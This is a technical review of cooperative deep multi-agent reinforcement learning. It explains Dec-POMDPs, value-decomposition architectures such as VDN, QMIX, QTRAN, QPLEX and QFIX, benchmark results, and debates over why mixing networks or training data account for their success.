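# Cooperative deep multi-agent reinforcement learning and the missing theory of its neural architectures

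## Teams of learning agents and the networks that control them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once with a shared reward. The "deep" versions use neural networks to choose actions or to estimate how good they are. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) dates the field's rapid growth to the mid-2010s, when researchers brought deep learning into it. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including warehouse robots, search and rescue, air traffic management and supply chains.

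Anyone who builds a team of learning agents has to decide how many networks to use, what input each one gets, and how to combine their outputs into a decision for the team. Theory gives little help with these choices. Many designs work well on the standard test tasks, but there is little proof that they should, and researchers disagree about which part of a design is responsible for its results.

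### A team task and its formal model

Box Pushing, one of the smaller tasks that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, has most of the difficulties of cooperative multi-agent learning. Two agents move on a grid that holds two small boxes and one large one, and the team earns reward by getting boxes to a target area. The large box earns the most, but it moves only if both agents push it from parallel cells at the same time. Each agent sees only part of the environment.

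The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current actions. In the notation of *Coordination Matters* (2026), a Dec-POMDP with $n$ agents consists of:

- a set of states $S$ (in Box Pushing, every arrangement of agents and boxes);
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
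- a transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, the probability of each next state;
- a reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ that the whole team shares;
- a set of possible observations $O_i$ for each agent, and an observation function that determines what each agent sees;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The bold $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$ is the joint action, the combination of the actions that all agents take at time $t$. Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_t^i \mid \tau_t^i)$, a rule that gives the probability of each of its actions in light of $\tau_t^i$, its own history of observations and actions. Training looks for the set of policies with the highest expected discounted reward,

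$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

An agent that cannot see everything needs its history, even when it acts alone, because one observation may not be enough. In a team, according to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), each agent must also predict what the others will do. In principle, it would keep a running estimate of the hidden state and of its teammates' policies or histories. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing such estimates exactly is usually infeasible. Practical systems instead use recurrent networks, which carry a short vector of numbers from one moment to the next as a kind of memory.

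The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Six agents with three actions each have $3^6 = 729$ joint actions. With two actions each, twelve agents have 4,096 and twenty have more than a million. A joint value function $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the expected future team reward for taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. A team that knew this function exactly and could see the state would only have to pick the joint action with the highest value.

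Two families of algorithms do most of the learning. Q-learning estimates the value function from experience. Its principle is that the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Training therefore shrinks the squared gap

$$\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - (r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a'))\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta'$ for a slightly older copy of them that keeps the target steady. Because the formula does not depend on who chose the action $a$, Q-learning can reuse old experience.

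Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Their estimates are noisy, so most current versions add a second network, the critic, which learns how much reward to expect and provides a baseline for judging the results of the policy network, the actor. Most also need on-policy data, meaning experience gathered by the policy currently being trained.

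### Why the two simplest designs struggle

Albrecht and colleagues present two ways to turn a team problem into a single-agent problem. A designer can treat the team as one agent, or treat each member as if it were alone.

The big agent needs one network with an output for every joint action. In one small battle from the StarCraft test suite, five agents with twelve actions each have 248,832 joint actions. In another, 27 agents with 36 actions each have about $10^{42}$, far more outputs than any computer could hold. Long before that point the network runs short of data, since each experience concerns only one joint action. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured this effect in a game where the team must split evenly between two actions. A joint network found all 20 of the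 best joint actions with six agents, but only 210 of 924 with twelve agents and the same amount of training. A single controller also needs every agent's observations at every moment, and separate robots may have no way to send them.

Separate learners avoid the explosion because each has a small network for its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. But this environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too, which is known as non-stationarity. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a moving-target problem, in which each agent's best policy shifts whenever the others' policies do. Most single-agent algorithms assume that the same action in the same state keeps the same consequences on average, which isn't true here. For example, if an agent's partner in Box Pushing has not yet learned to push, the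 agent may wrongly learn that the large box never moves.

Exploration makes matters worse, because agents have to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and when one of them does, the whole team's reward may drop. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partners can then mistake the temporary drop for a failure and fall back on safe individual behaviour, which destroys the coordination they had built up.

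### Central training, separate action

Most current systems take a middle course called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, so the learning algorithm can use the complete state and every agent's observations. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

Extra information during training helps with credit assignment, the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. Suppose one agent in Box Pushing delivers a small box for a reward of 1 while its partner wanders about. Both agents receive 1, so the reward alone doesn't show which of them earned it.

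Value decomposition is one common answer. It builds the joint value function out of smaller functions, usually one for each agent. The difference from separate learning shows up most clearly in a one-shot game, a task with a single decision and no later states. A separate learner trains its own value $Q_i$ to predict the whole team reward, with the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(\mathbf{a}) - Q_i(a_i)\big)^2,$$

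and so the wandering agent's value for "wander" moves towards 1. The simplest form of value decomposition trains the sum of the individual values instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(\mathbf{a}) - \textstyle\sum_i Q_i(a_i)\big)^2.$$

If the first agent's value for "deliver" is already 1, the sum is correct when the wanderer's value is 0, so training doesn't raise the wanderer's value. The networks still need many examples to learn each agent's share, but they learn the shares together.

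Neither rule removes a second difficulty, relative overgeneralisation. This is the tendency to undervalue an action that is best when teammates match it, because it pays badly on average while they do not. The Penalty Game, in the version that Castellini and colleagues use, shows it with only two agents. The numbers are the team's reward:

| | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B | Teammate plays C |
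|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The agents do best when both play A or both play C. Early in training, though, each agent's teammate acts more or less at random, so A and C each earn an average reward of 0, while B earns one third. Both agents therefore drift towards B, and once both play B, neither gains by switching alone.

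A sum of individual values fails in the same way. If the training data cover all nine joint actions equally, the sum that fits the table with the least squared error assigns a value of 5/9 to both agents playing B and −1/9 to both playing A. The network therefore ranks the wrong joint action first even when it has minimised its error.

The effect is stronger in larger teams. In the Climb Game, another of these one-shot games, $n$ agents earn $n$ if all of them choose a particular action, $n/2$ if none of them does, and nothing otherwise. With six agents and three actions, one of the 729 joint actions earns 6, 64 earn 3, and the other 664 earn nothing. If an agent's teammates act randomly, the ideal action earns about 0.02 on average and each of the two safe actions about 0.4. The ideal action looks better only if each teammate chooses it more than about 47% of the time. Agents that start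 out acting randomly choose it 33% of the time, and learning from these averages lowers that figure.

### One typical system, step by step

QMIX is the best-known system with a mixing network, which combines the agents' individual values into one team value. The settings below come from *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026), which uses them for methods of this type. The task is a StarCraft battle in which five Marines, each controlled by one agent, fight six enemy Marines.

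At every time step, each agent's network receives 55 numbers describing its soldier's health and possible moves, and the position and health of any allies and enemies within sight. A recurrent layer of 64 units combines these numbers with information carried over from earlier steps. The network then outputs twelve values, one for each action: moving in four directions, stopping, doing nothing (for dead soldiers), and attacking each of the six enemies. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but to explore, it picks at random every time at the start of training and 5% of the time later on. The system stores what happened in a memory called the replay buffer.

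To learn, the algorithm draws a batch of past experience from the buffer. It feeds the values of the five actions the agents chose into the mixing network, together with a 98-number description of the whole battlefield that no single agent could see. The mixing network outputs one team value, $Q^{tot}$, which the algorithm compares with the reward plus the discounted team value of the next step, as in ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm then backpropagates the error through the mixing network into the five agent networks. The mixing network divides credit among the agents in this step, because each agent's value changes by an amount that depends on how strongly the team value responds to it in that situation.

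The mixing network in QMIX obeys one restriction, the monotonicity constraint: the team value may never fall when one agent's individual value rises. In symbols,

$$\frac{\partial Q^{tot}}{\partial Q^i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

When each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action also has the highest team value. This property, the individual-global-max condition (IGM), lets the team act without central control. Five agents with twelve actions each compare 60 values in total, instead of 248,832, one for each joint action. The tradeoff is that the network cannot represent every joint value function. It cannot represent the Penalty Game's, because whether A is better than C depends on what the teammate does.

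After training, the designer discards the mixing network and the battlefield description and deploys only the five agent networks, each of which runs on its own agent's observations. In many systems these are copies of a single network, a practice called parameter sharing.

Policy-gradient systems follow the same pattern. In MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), each agent has a policy network, and a central critic estimates the expected reward using information from the whole team. The critic only helps train the policies, so the designer discards it afterwards too. IPPO, a simpler variant, gives each agent its own critic, so it is a form of independent learning. Tessera and colleagues use both as standard baselines.

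### The usual tests and recent results

A handful of simulated tasks supplies most of the evidence in this field:

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent one unit in a small battle of the video game StarCraft II, against enemies under the control of a built-in script.
- SMACv2 draws the starting positions and the types of unit at random, so that a team cannot simply learn one fixed battle by heart.
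- The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) are simple movement and signalling tasks; in Simple Spread, for example, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding.
- Overcooked puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they prepare and deliver soups as fast as they can; in the original version both see the whole room.
- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with clues.
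- Google Research Football sets a few players against scripted opponents in short scenes near the goal.

Researchers also use SMAX, which *GARDEN* (2026) describes as a reimplementation of the StarCraft challenge in JAX, a programming framework for fast parallel training.

Recent systems do very well on the StarCraft battles. Jo and colleagues extend QMIX with additional value functions that track the second- and third-best joint actions, in case one of them later proves best. Averaged over six difficult maps and five training runs, their method wins 73.4% of battles, against 43.9% for QMIX. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports win rates of 99.2% on a map where six units face 24 and 89.4% on one where six face eight, compared with 37.6% and 12.8% for QMIX. *HySTAR* (2026), which uses a different design, has the best reported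 result on 11 of 12 maps, including 98.3% on the same six-against-eight battle.

Each of these papers uses its own baselines and training conditions, so the numbers compare methods within a paper but are little help in judging which of the three new systems is best. They do show that maps on which QMIX loses most of its battles are now close to solved. Success on StarCraft may not carry over to other tasks, though. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested leading StarCraft and football methods on tasks without opponents, they found that many can do worse than standard, older algorithms.

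### What the success leaves unexplained

Castellini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deep learning had brought great success on cooperative tasks, yet "it remains unclear what the employed neural networks are learning", or how to improve them on the problems where they fail. They also pointed out that nobody had a method to predict, before building the system, how accurately a given decomposition would represent the values of a given problem.

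Higher win rates do not show what a team has learned or why it plays better. A team that wins 98% of its battles may have learned an accurate joint value function, a poor one that happens to rank the right action first in the situations it meets, or a simple routine that beats this particular opponent. A new system also usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, including its networks, exploration method and tuning.

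Researchers have offered five explanations of why these systems work. They differ mostly in emphasis, and the same person may hold several of them:

- The form of the mixing network explains the success, because it lets agents choose separately and still arrive at the joint action that the team values most.
- Data collection and training explain it, because a network that learns from the right experience can do well even if its architecture could not represent every joint value correctly.
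- Well-tuned policy gradients are enough, and much of the specialised machinery for teams adds little to them.
- The team's symmetry explains it: many agents are interchangeable, and a network with this fact built in has far less to learn.
- The test tasks are easier than they look, and agents can often score well on them with less memory and less coordination than the Dec-POMDP model would lead one to expect.

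## The view that the mixing network's form explains success

Training can only produce a function that the network can express. On this view, a good design makes use of that limit. If the mixing network can express only team values that separate agents can act on consistently, training cannot produce a team whose members each choose the action that looks best to them but whose joint action is assigned a low value by the network. Most of the argument is based on four designs from 2017 to 2020, which differ in how many joint value functions they allow and how strictly they keep the agents consistent.

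### What the IGM condition requires

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, stated the individual-global-max condition formally. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that allows for ties:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q^{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) = \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(\tau_1, a_1) \times \dots \times \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(\tau_n, a_n).$$

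Here $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ stands for all the agents' histories together, "arg max" means the set of actions with the highest value, and the multiplication sign means every combination of one action from each set.

The condition lets trained agents act without central control, and it also helps during training. The Q-learning target contains the value of the best next joint action, and the algorithm can find that action by maximising each agent's value function separately.

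IGM concerns the network's estimate, which may be wrong. If $Q^{tot}$ ranks a bad joint action first, the agents will jointly choose it. The individual functions need not predict reward either. Baisero and colleagues call them utilities, because only the way each function ranks its agent's actions affects which action the agent chooses.

Some joint value functions cannot satisfy the condition. In the Penalty Game from the previous section, for example, the two best joint actions, (A,A) and (C,C), tie at 2, so A and C would both have to be best actions for each agent. Combining the agents' best actions could then give (A,C), which has a reward of −2. Slightly raising the reward for (A,A) breaks the tie and solves the problem. Partial observation is harder to get around. Since $Q_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own history, the agent's best action must be the same in all situations it cannot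 tell apart, even if the ideal choice depends on something that only a teammate saw.

### VDN: a plain sum

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced value decomposition networks (VDN) in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. VDN uses the sum of individual values described in the previous section. They were partly motivated by a failure of central controllers that they call the "lazy agent" problem. In simple two-player tasks, one agent learned something useful and the other stayed idle. They compare this to a football team in which one player has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

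Adding up the agents' values is a natural choice when the team's reward is itself a sum of terms, each depending on what one agent sees and does. The team's expected future reward is then also a sum with one term per agent. Each term may still depend on more than one agent, since one agent's actions can change what another encounters later, but VDN approximates it from a single agent's history.

IGM holds because each term contains only one agent's action, so maximising the terms separately maximises the total. But the sum is a strong restriction, because in any given situation, switching an agent from one action to another must change the team value by the same amount whatever its teammates do. For two agents with three actions each, a sum has five free parameters to fit the values of nine joint actions.

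### A game that the sum gets wrong

Son and colleagues used a small one-shot game to show how this restriction can hurt performance. Two agents earn 8 if both play A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 | −5.33 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 | −4.00 |
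| Column mean | −5.33 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.44 |

Suppose the training data contain all nine joint actions equally often. The sum with the smallest squared error then has errors that cancel out in every row and every column, and only one function does that: row mean plus column mean minus overall mean. It gives

- both play A: −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22;
- exactly one plays A: −5.33 − 4.00 + 4.44 = −4.89;
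- neither plays A: −4.00 − 4.00 + 4.44 = −3.56.

The best joint action comes last, and the team avoids A.

Networks trained on the game come close to these numbers. After 20,000 steps of random play, the values from Son and colleagues' VDN were −5.42 for (A,A), between −4.70 and −3.87 for joint actions with one A, and between −3.63 and −3.02 for the rest. These are somewhat above the exact fit, perhaps because training had not quite finished, but their order is the same. The agents chose (C,B). Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *QPLEX* and got −6.2 for (A,A) and −4.9 for joint actions with one A, which matches the calculation.

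### QMIX: any monotone combination

*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a mixing network subject only to the monotonicity constraint. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that this constraint is enough for the agents to choose separately. If one agent in any joint action switches to the action it values most, its individual value cannot fall, so the team value cannot fall either. The same holds as each of the other agents switches in turn. The joint action made up of every agent's own best choice therefore has a team value at least as high as that of any other joint action.

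The mixing network is small, with a single hidden layer of 32 units in the StarCraft experiments. Its weights must be zero or positive, which makes its output monotone in its inputs. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the global state as input and output these weights, with an absolute-value function at the end to remove any minus signs. The state does not enter the mixing network directly, because the team value would then have to be monotone in the state too. With hypernetworks, the state can affect the team value in any way, so an agent can count for a lot in one situation and very little in another.

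With a large enough mixing network and full observation, QMIX can represent any joint value function in which each agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever its teammates do. For example, suppose two agents earn 0 if both play A, 1 if only one plays B, and 8 if both play B. B is always the better choice, so the game is monotone. It is not additive, because switching to B gains 1 when the other agent plays A and 7 when the other agent plays B.

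Rashid and colleagues built a two-step task around this game. The first agent chooses whether the team plays it or a second game that always gives a reward of 7. VDN ranked the actions in the first game correctly but valued its best outcome at 6.51, so the agent chose the second game. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, so the agent chose the first. Errors in the size of value estimates can therefore lead to bad decisions earlier in a task, even when the final actions are ranked correctly.

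QMIX fails on the 3-by-3 game too. Son and colleagues' version gave every joint action that includes A a value of −8.08 and the others about 0. Once both agents rank A last, a monotone function can't do much better, because it can't value (A,A) above the joint actions with one A. The best fit therefore gives all five joint actions that include A the same value, −8, which is the mean of their payoffs (one 8 and four −12s).

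However, another monotone function has a smaller error. It assigns 8 to (A,A) and −6 to every other joint action. Its squared errors add up to 288, compared with 320 for the fit at −8 and 0, and it makes A each agent's best action. So monotonicity does not force the team to make the wrong choice, even though it rules out an exact fit. Relative overgeneralisation probably causes the mistake. Both agents are likely to rank A last early on, and the mixing network then converges to the best fit for that ranking.

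### QTRAN: penalties in place of a restriction

QTRAN puts no restriction on the joint value function. It trains a network for each agent, a joint network $Q^{jt}$ that takes everyone's actions into account, and a further network whose output $V$ does not depend on the actions. The agents act on their individual values. Let $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ be the joint action in which every agent takes its own best action. QTRAN trains the networks towards

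$$\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, a_i) + V(\boldsymbol{\tau}) - Q^{jt}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}, \\ \geq 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The shifted sum equals the joint value at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ and is at least as large as the joint value everywhere else. Since $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ has the highest sum, it also has the highest joint value.

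In the 3-by-3 game, the joint network learned the rewards almost exactly. The individual values added up to 8.00 for (A,A) and to at most 6.13 for any other pair of actions, so both agents chose A. The sum for (A,B) was 6.13, far from the true reward of −12, but the agents choose correctly as long as (A,A) has the highest sum.

QTRAN adds the square of each violation of the two conditions to the training loss instead of enforcing the conditions through its architecture. This makes violations smaller but does not rule them out, so IGM may hold only approximately.

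Researchers dispute which functions QTRAN can represent. In a one-shot game with a single best joint action, suitable individual values always exist, because one can set the values of each agent's other actions only slightly below that of its best one. Son and colleagues claimed more broadly that their conditions are also necessary for IGM if one may rescale the individual values. Baisero and colleagues object that the argument shows only that some suitable rescaling exists. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that the proofs show that QTRAN satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

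### QPLEX: restricting only the advantages

Wang and colleagues wanted to build IGM into the network without excluding any function that satisfies it. They split each agent's value into two parts: $V_i$, the value of its best action, and the advantage $A_i = Q_i - V_i$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Only the advantages affect which action an agent chooses, so only they need a restriction. QPLEX first rescales and shifts each agent's values using information from the whole team, and then computes

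$$Q^{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i V_i(\boldsymbol{\tau}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(\boldsymbol{\tau}, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0.$$

The second sum is zero if every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise, so the best joint action is the combination of individual best actions. The weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action, so they can make each shortfall as large or as small as needed to fit the data.

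In the 3-by-3 game, for example, let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B and C, and let the $V_i$ add up to 8. When only one agent plays A, a weight of 20 on the other's advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. When neither plays A, a weight of 4 on each advantage gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. These values match the payoffs exactly, and QPLEX learned them to within about 0.2 in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

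Baisero and colleagues showed that most of this machinery is unnecessary. One positive weight for the whole team is enough:

$$Q^{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) = w(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i(\tau_i, a_i) + b(\boldsymbol{\tau}), \qquad w > 0.$$

In the same game, $b$ is 8, and $w$ is 20 when one agent plays A and 4 when neither does. The QFIX method adds such a layer to VDN or QMIX, which extends either one to the full set of IGM functions.

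The designs can now be put in order:

$$\text{sums (VDN)} \subset \text{monotone functions (QMIX)} \subset \text{IGM functions (QPLEX, QFIX)} \subset \text{all joint value functions}.$$

Games in this report illustrate each step. The game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 8 is monotone but not additive, the 3-by-3 game satisfies IGM but is not monotone, and the Penalty Game does not satisfy IGM. QTRAN does not fit into the order because its joint network can represent even the Penalty Game but guarantees IGM only if training removes every violation.

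The completeness results for QPLEX and QFIX assume networks large enough to approximate any function and weights that depend on the agents' histories. Baisero and colleagues point out that practical versions of QPLEX often use weights that depend on the global state instead. These versions still satisfy IGM but cannot represent every IGM function.

### How the designs have performed

The original StarCraft results strongly favoured QMIX over VDN and independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone. The table shows the median win rates, in per cent, that Rashid and colleagues reported on seven of their 14 maps.

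| Battle | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mixed units against 8 | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| 24 mixed units against 24 | 99 | 94 | 85 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are now history. On the last of these maps, the best recent systems win nearly every battle.

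QPLEX did better still, with an average win rate across 17 maps at least ten percentage points above that of every other method Wang and colleagues tested. One of those methods, Qatten, is almost the same as QPLEX without the correction that makes QPLEX complete, so the comparison is fairly direct evidence that the correction helps.

More recent comparisons favour QPLEX over QMIX but give neither a clear lead over other kinds of algorithm. Papadopoulos and colleagues found QPLEX, MAPPO and two other methods the most consistent on their cooperative tasks. QMIX was mediocre on most of these tasks and failed completely on a warehouse task, where QPLEX did notably better. However, QMIX earned the highest rewards on a set of games from the PettingZoo collection. In *VolleyBots* (2025), a simulation in which drones play volleyball, QMIX could not complete any of three cooperative tasks that MAPPO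 and two other on-policy methods completed. MADDPG also failed. It reuses old experience, as QMIX does, but has no monotone mixing network, so the mixing network may not be why QMIX failed.

*Coordination Matters* reports that when the number of agents on a small grid rose from three to five, returns fell significantly for MAPPO and independent learners but did not change significantly for VDN, QMIX or QTRAN. This comparison does not rank the methods, but it suggests that decomposition of some kind helped and that the differences between the three kinds mattered less.

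QFIX provides the best recent evidence about the mixing network's form. Baisero and colleagues tested it on nine SMACv2 scenarios with five to 20 units on each side. VDN was not competitive, QMIX often learned quickly and then levelled off, and QPLEX was excellent in some scenarios but unstable in two. VDN with QFIX's extra layer matched or slightly beat QPLEX and learned more stably. Its mixing network was also smaller, with about 20,000 weights in one set of five-against-five battles, compared with 135,000 for QPLEX and 38,000 for QMIX.

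Still, the extra layer not only widens the range of functions VDN can represent but also brings in information from the whole team, which plain VDN lacks. A programming detail also mattered: blocking the error signal from flowing back through the advantages in the correction term improved results significantly. Baisero and colleagues write that the reason "is not fully understood".

### Attempts to make the mixing readable

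If the mixing network explains the success, people should be able to inspect it to see how it divides credit, but in practice this is difficult. *QLLM* (2025) criticises mixing networks for limited interpretability and slow training, and questions whether credit assignment needs them. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) keeps value decomposition but represents the interactions among agents explicitly.

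Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present CMQ, a system whose mixing network includes a layer of 16 "cooperation concepts". For each concept, the network estimates from the global state the probability that the concept is active. It also computes two weighted combinations of the agents' values, one for when the concept is active and one for when it is not, and blends them according to that probability. The team value is a weighted sum of the 16 results plus a term that depends only on the state. A person who thinks a concept's probability is wrong can change it, say from 0.1 to 1, and see how the team value changes.

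Ge and colleagues report higher win rates than QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX on most of their StarCraft maps, with nearly perfect play on the map where six units face 24. The evidence that people can understand the concepts is weaker. In one battle, Ge and colleagues picked an active concept at random and compared the agents' contributions with their health and their distance from the enemy. One soldier's contribution was high while it was apparently under attack and strongly negative once it was dead. The pattern is sensible, but readers cannot infer the concept's meaning from it. Correcting a concept after training cannot change how the agents play, since they act on their individual values and no longer use the mixing network.

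### Why more expressive networks have not always scored higher

The mixing networks that can represent the widest range of functions have often not scored best, though one might expect them to if form explains success. QTRAN solves the 3-by-3 game, but it came last in Wang and colleagues' StarCraft comparison. Weighted QMIX, which gives better joint actions more weight in training to escape the limits of monotone functions, did about as well as QMIX across the 17 maps. CMQ is a simple weighted sum once the state is fixed, so it can represent less than QMIX, but it still beat QPLEX on most maps in Ge and colleagues' tests.

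The finding hardest to reconcile with this view comes from Rashid and colleagues. On the StarCraft maps they studied, the mixing function QMIX learned was almost linear at nearly every moment. When they removed the nonlinearity but kept both layers of weights, QMIX did nearly as well as the original. A single linear layer can represent exactly the same mixing functions as two, but it did worse on the two harder maps, so the second layer must have helped by making training easier. Access to the global state also mattered. Adding a state-dependent term to VDN improved its performance, though not enough to match QMIX.

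Defenders of the view have two good replies. The first is that IGM has to hold exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that QTRAN does badly on StarCraft because its agents collect training data by mostly taking their individual best actions. If these don't match the best joint action, the data are poor. QPLEX, which can represent a similarly wide range of functions, has no such mismatch and did much better.

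The other reply is that a wider range helps only on tasks that need it. Son and colleagues tested this with a hunting game in which predators earn 1 point for catching prey together and lose points when one catches it alone. With a small penalty, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to hunt. As the penalty grew, VDN and QMIX fell further behind, and with four predators they learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN's basic version never reached a positive score at the highest penalty with four predators, but a variant with stricter conditions kept improving. If the penalty for a lone attempt is rarely this severe in StarCraft battles, a nearly linear mixing function may be enough for them.

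These replies support the narrower claim that exact consistency between the agents and the team value seems to matter on many tasks, while the ability to represent non-monotone values matters mainly where failed coordination is heavily penalized. Even there, the mixing network's form only partly explains success. The additive fit of −6.22 assumes that each agent plays A a third of the time. If both agents independently played A more than 37.5% of the time, A would have the higher average reward for each of them, and even VDN's plain sum would rank (A,A) first.

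## The view that data collection and training explain success

The sum that undervalued (A,A) in the 3-by-3 game was trained on data from agents that chose their actions at random. When a network cannot fit every joint value, training makes its errors smallest on the joint actions that appear most often in the data. Since a team usually collects its own data, its behaviour during learning affects where the errors fall. On this view, even a plain sum can guide a team well if it is accurate for the joint actions the team takes, and errors on the rest matter much less.

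The main theoretical work behind this view is *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), from the group that designed QPLEX. It examines why value decomposition works, whether it converges and when it fails, and its answers depend heavily on the data.

### Learning as a series of fits

Wang and colleagues replace the messy process of training a network with a simpler one, factorised fitted Q-iteration. It starts from a dataset in which each record contains the agents' observations $\mathbf{x}$, their joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the reward $r$ and the next observations $\mathbf{x}'$. Each round has three steps:

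1. Freeze the current team value function $Q^{(t)}$.
2. For every record, compute the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^{(t)}(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{a}')$.
3. Find the permitted function that comes closest to the targets, and use it as $Q^{(t+1)}$.

In symbols, the third step is

$$Q^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(y - Q^{tot}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{a}))^2\big].$$

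The set $\mathcal{Q}$ of permitted functions represents the architecture. For VDN it contains all sums of individual values, and for QPLEX all functions that satisfy IGM. The individual values have no targets of their own and result from fitting the team's targets.

Deep Q-learning does something similar by computing its targets from an older copy of the network, which Wang and colleagues updated every 200 episodes. The main difference is that fitted Q-iteration finds the best fit exactly, while deep Q-learning takes many small steps towards it and may not reach it.

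### Credit assignment that nobody programmed

For sums, the best fit has a simple formula. Suppose that every agent sees the state and that the agents who collected the data chose their actions independently. One round then gives agent $i$ the value

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s, a_i\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s\big].$$

The first term is the average return when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates act as they do in the data. The second is $(n-1)/n$ times the average return over all joint actions. One can also add a constant to one agent's values and subtract it from another's, which changes neither the sum nor any agent's choice. With two agents, the individual values sum to the row mean plus the column mean minus the overall mean, as in the previous section.

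In Box Pushing, suppose one agent delivers a small box half the time, for a reward of 1, while its partner wanders without affecting anything. The average return is 0.5 overall, 1 when the first agent delivers and 0 when it does not. The formula gives the first agent 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for delivering and −0.25 for not delivering. The partner gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for every action. The team value is therefore correctly 1 with a delivery and 0 without one, and the partner has no reason to prefer one action over another.

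VDN compares an agent's action with an average because it fits a sum by least squares, not because the comparison is written into its code. Wang and colleagues point out that this closely resembles counterfactual credit assignment, which some policy-gradient methods compute explicitly. Those methods subtract the whole average rather than $(n-1)/n$ of it. If every joint action earned 1, they would credit each agent with 0, whereas the least-squares solution gives each agent $1/n$, so that the shares add up to the reward. The total has to be right because Q-learning uses it in the next round's targets.

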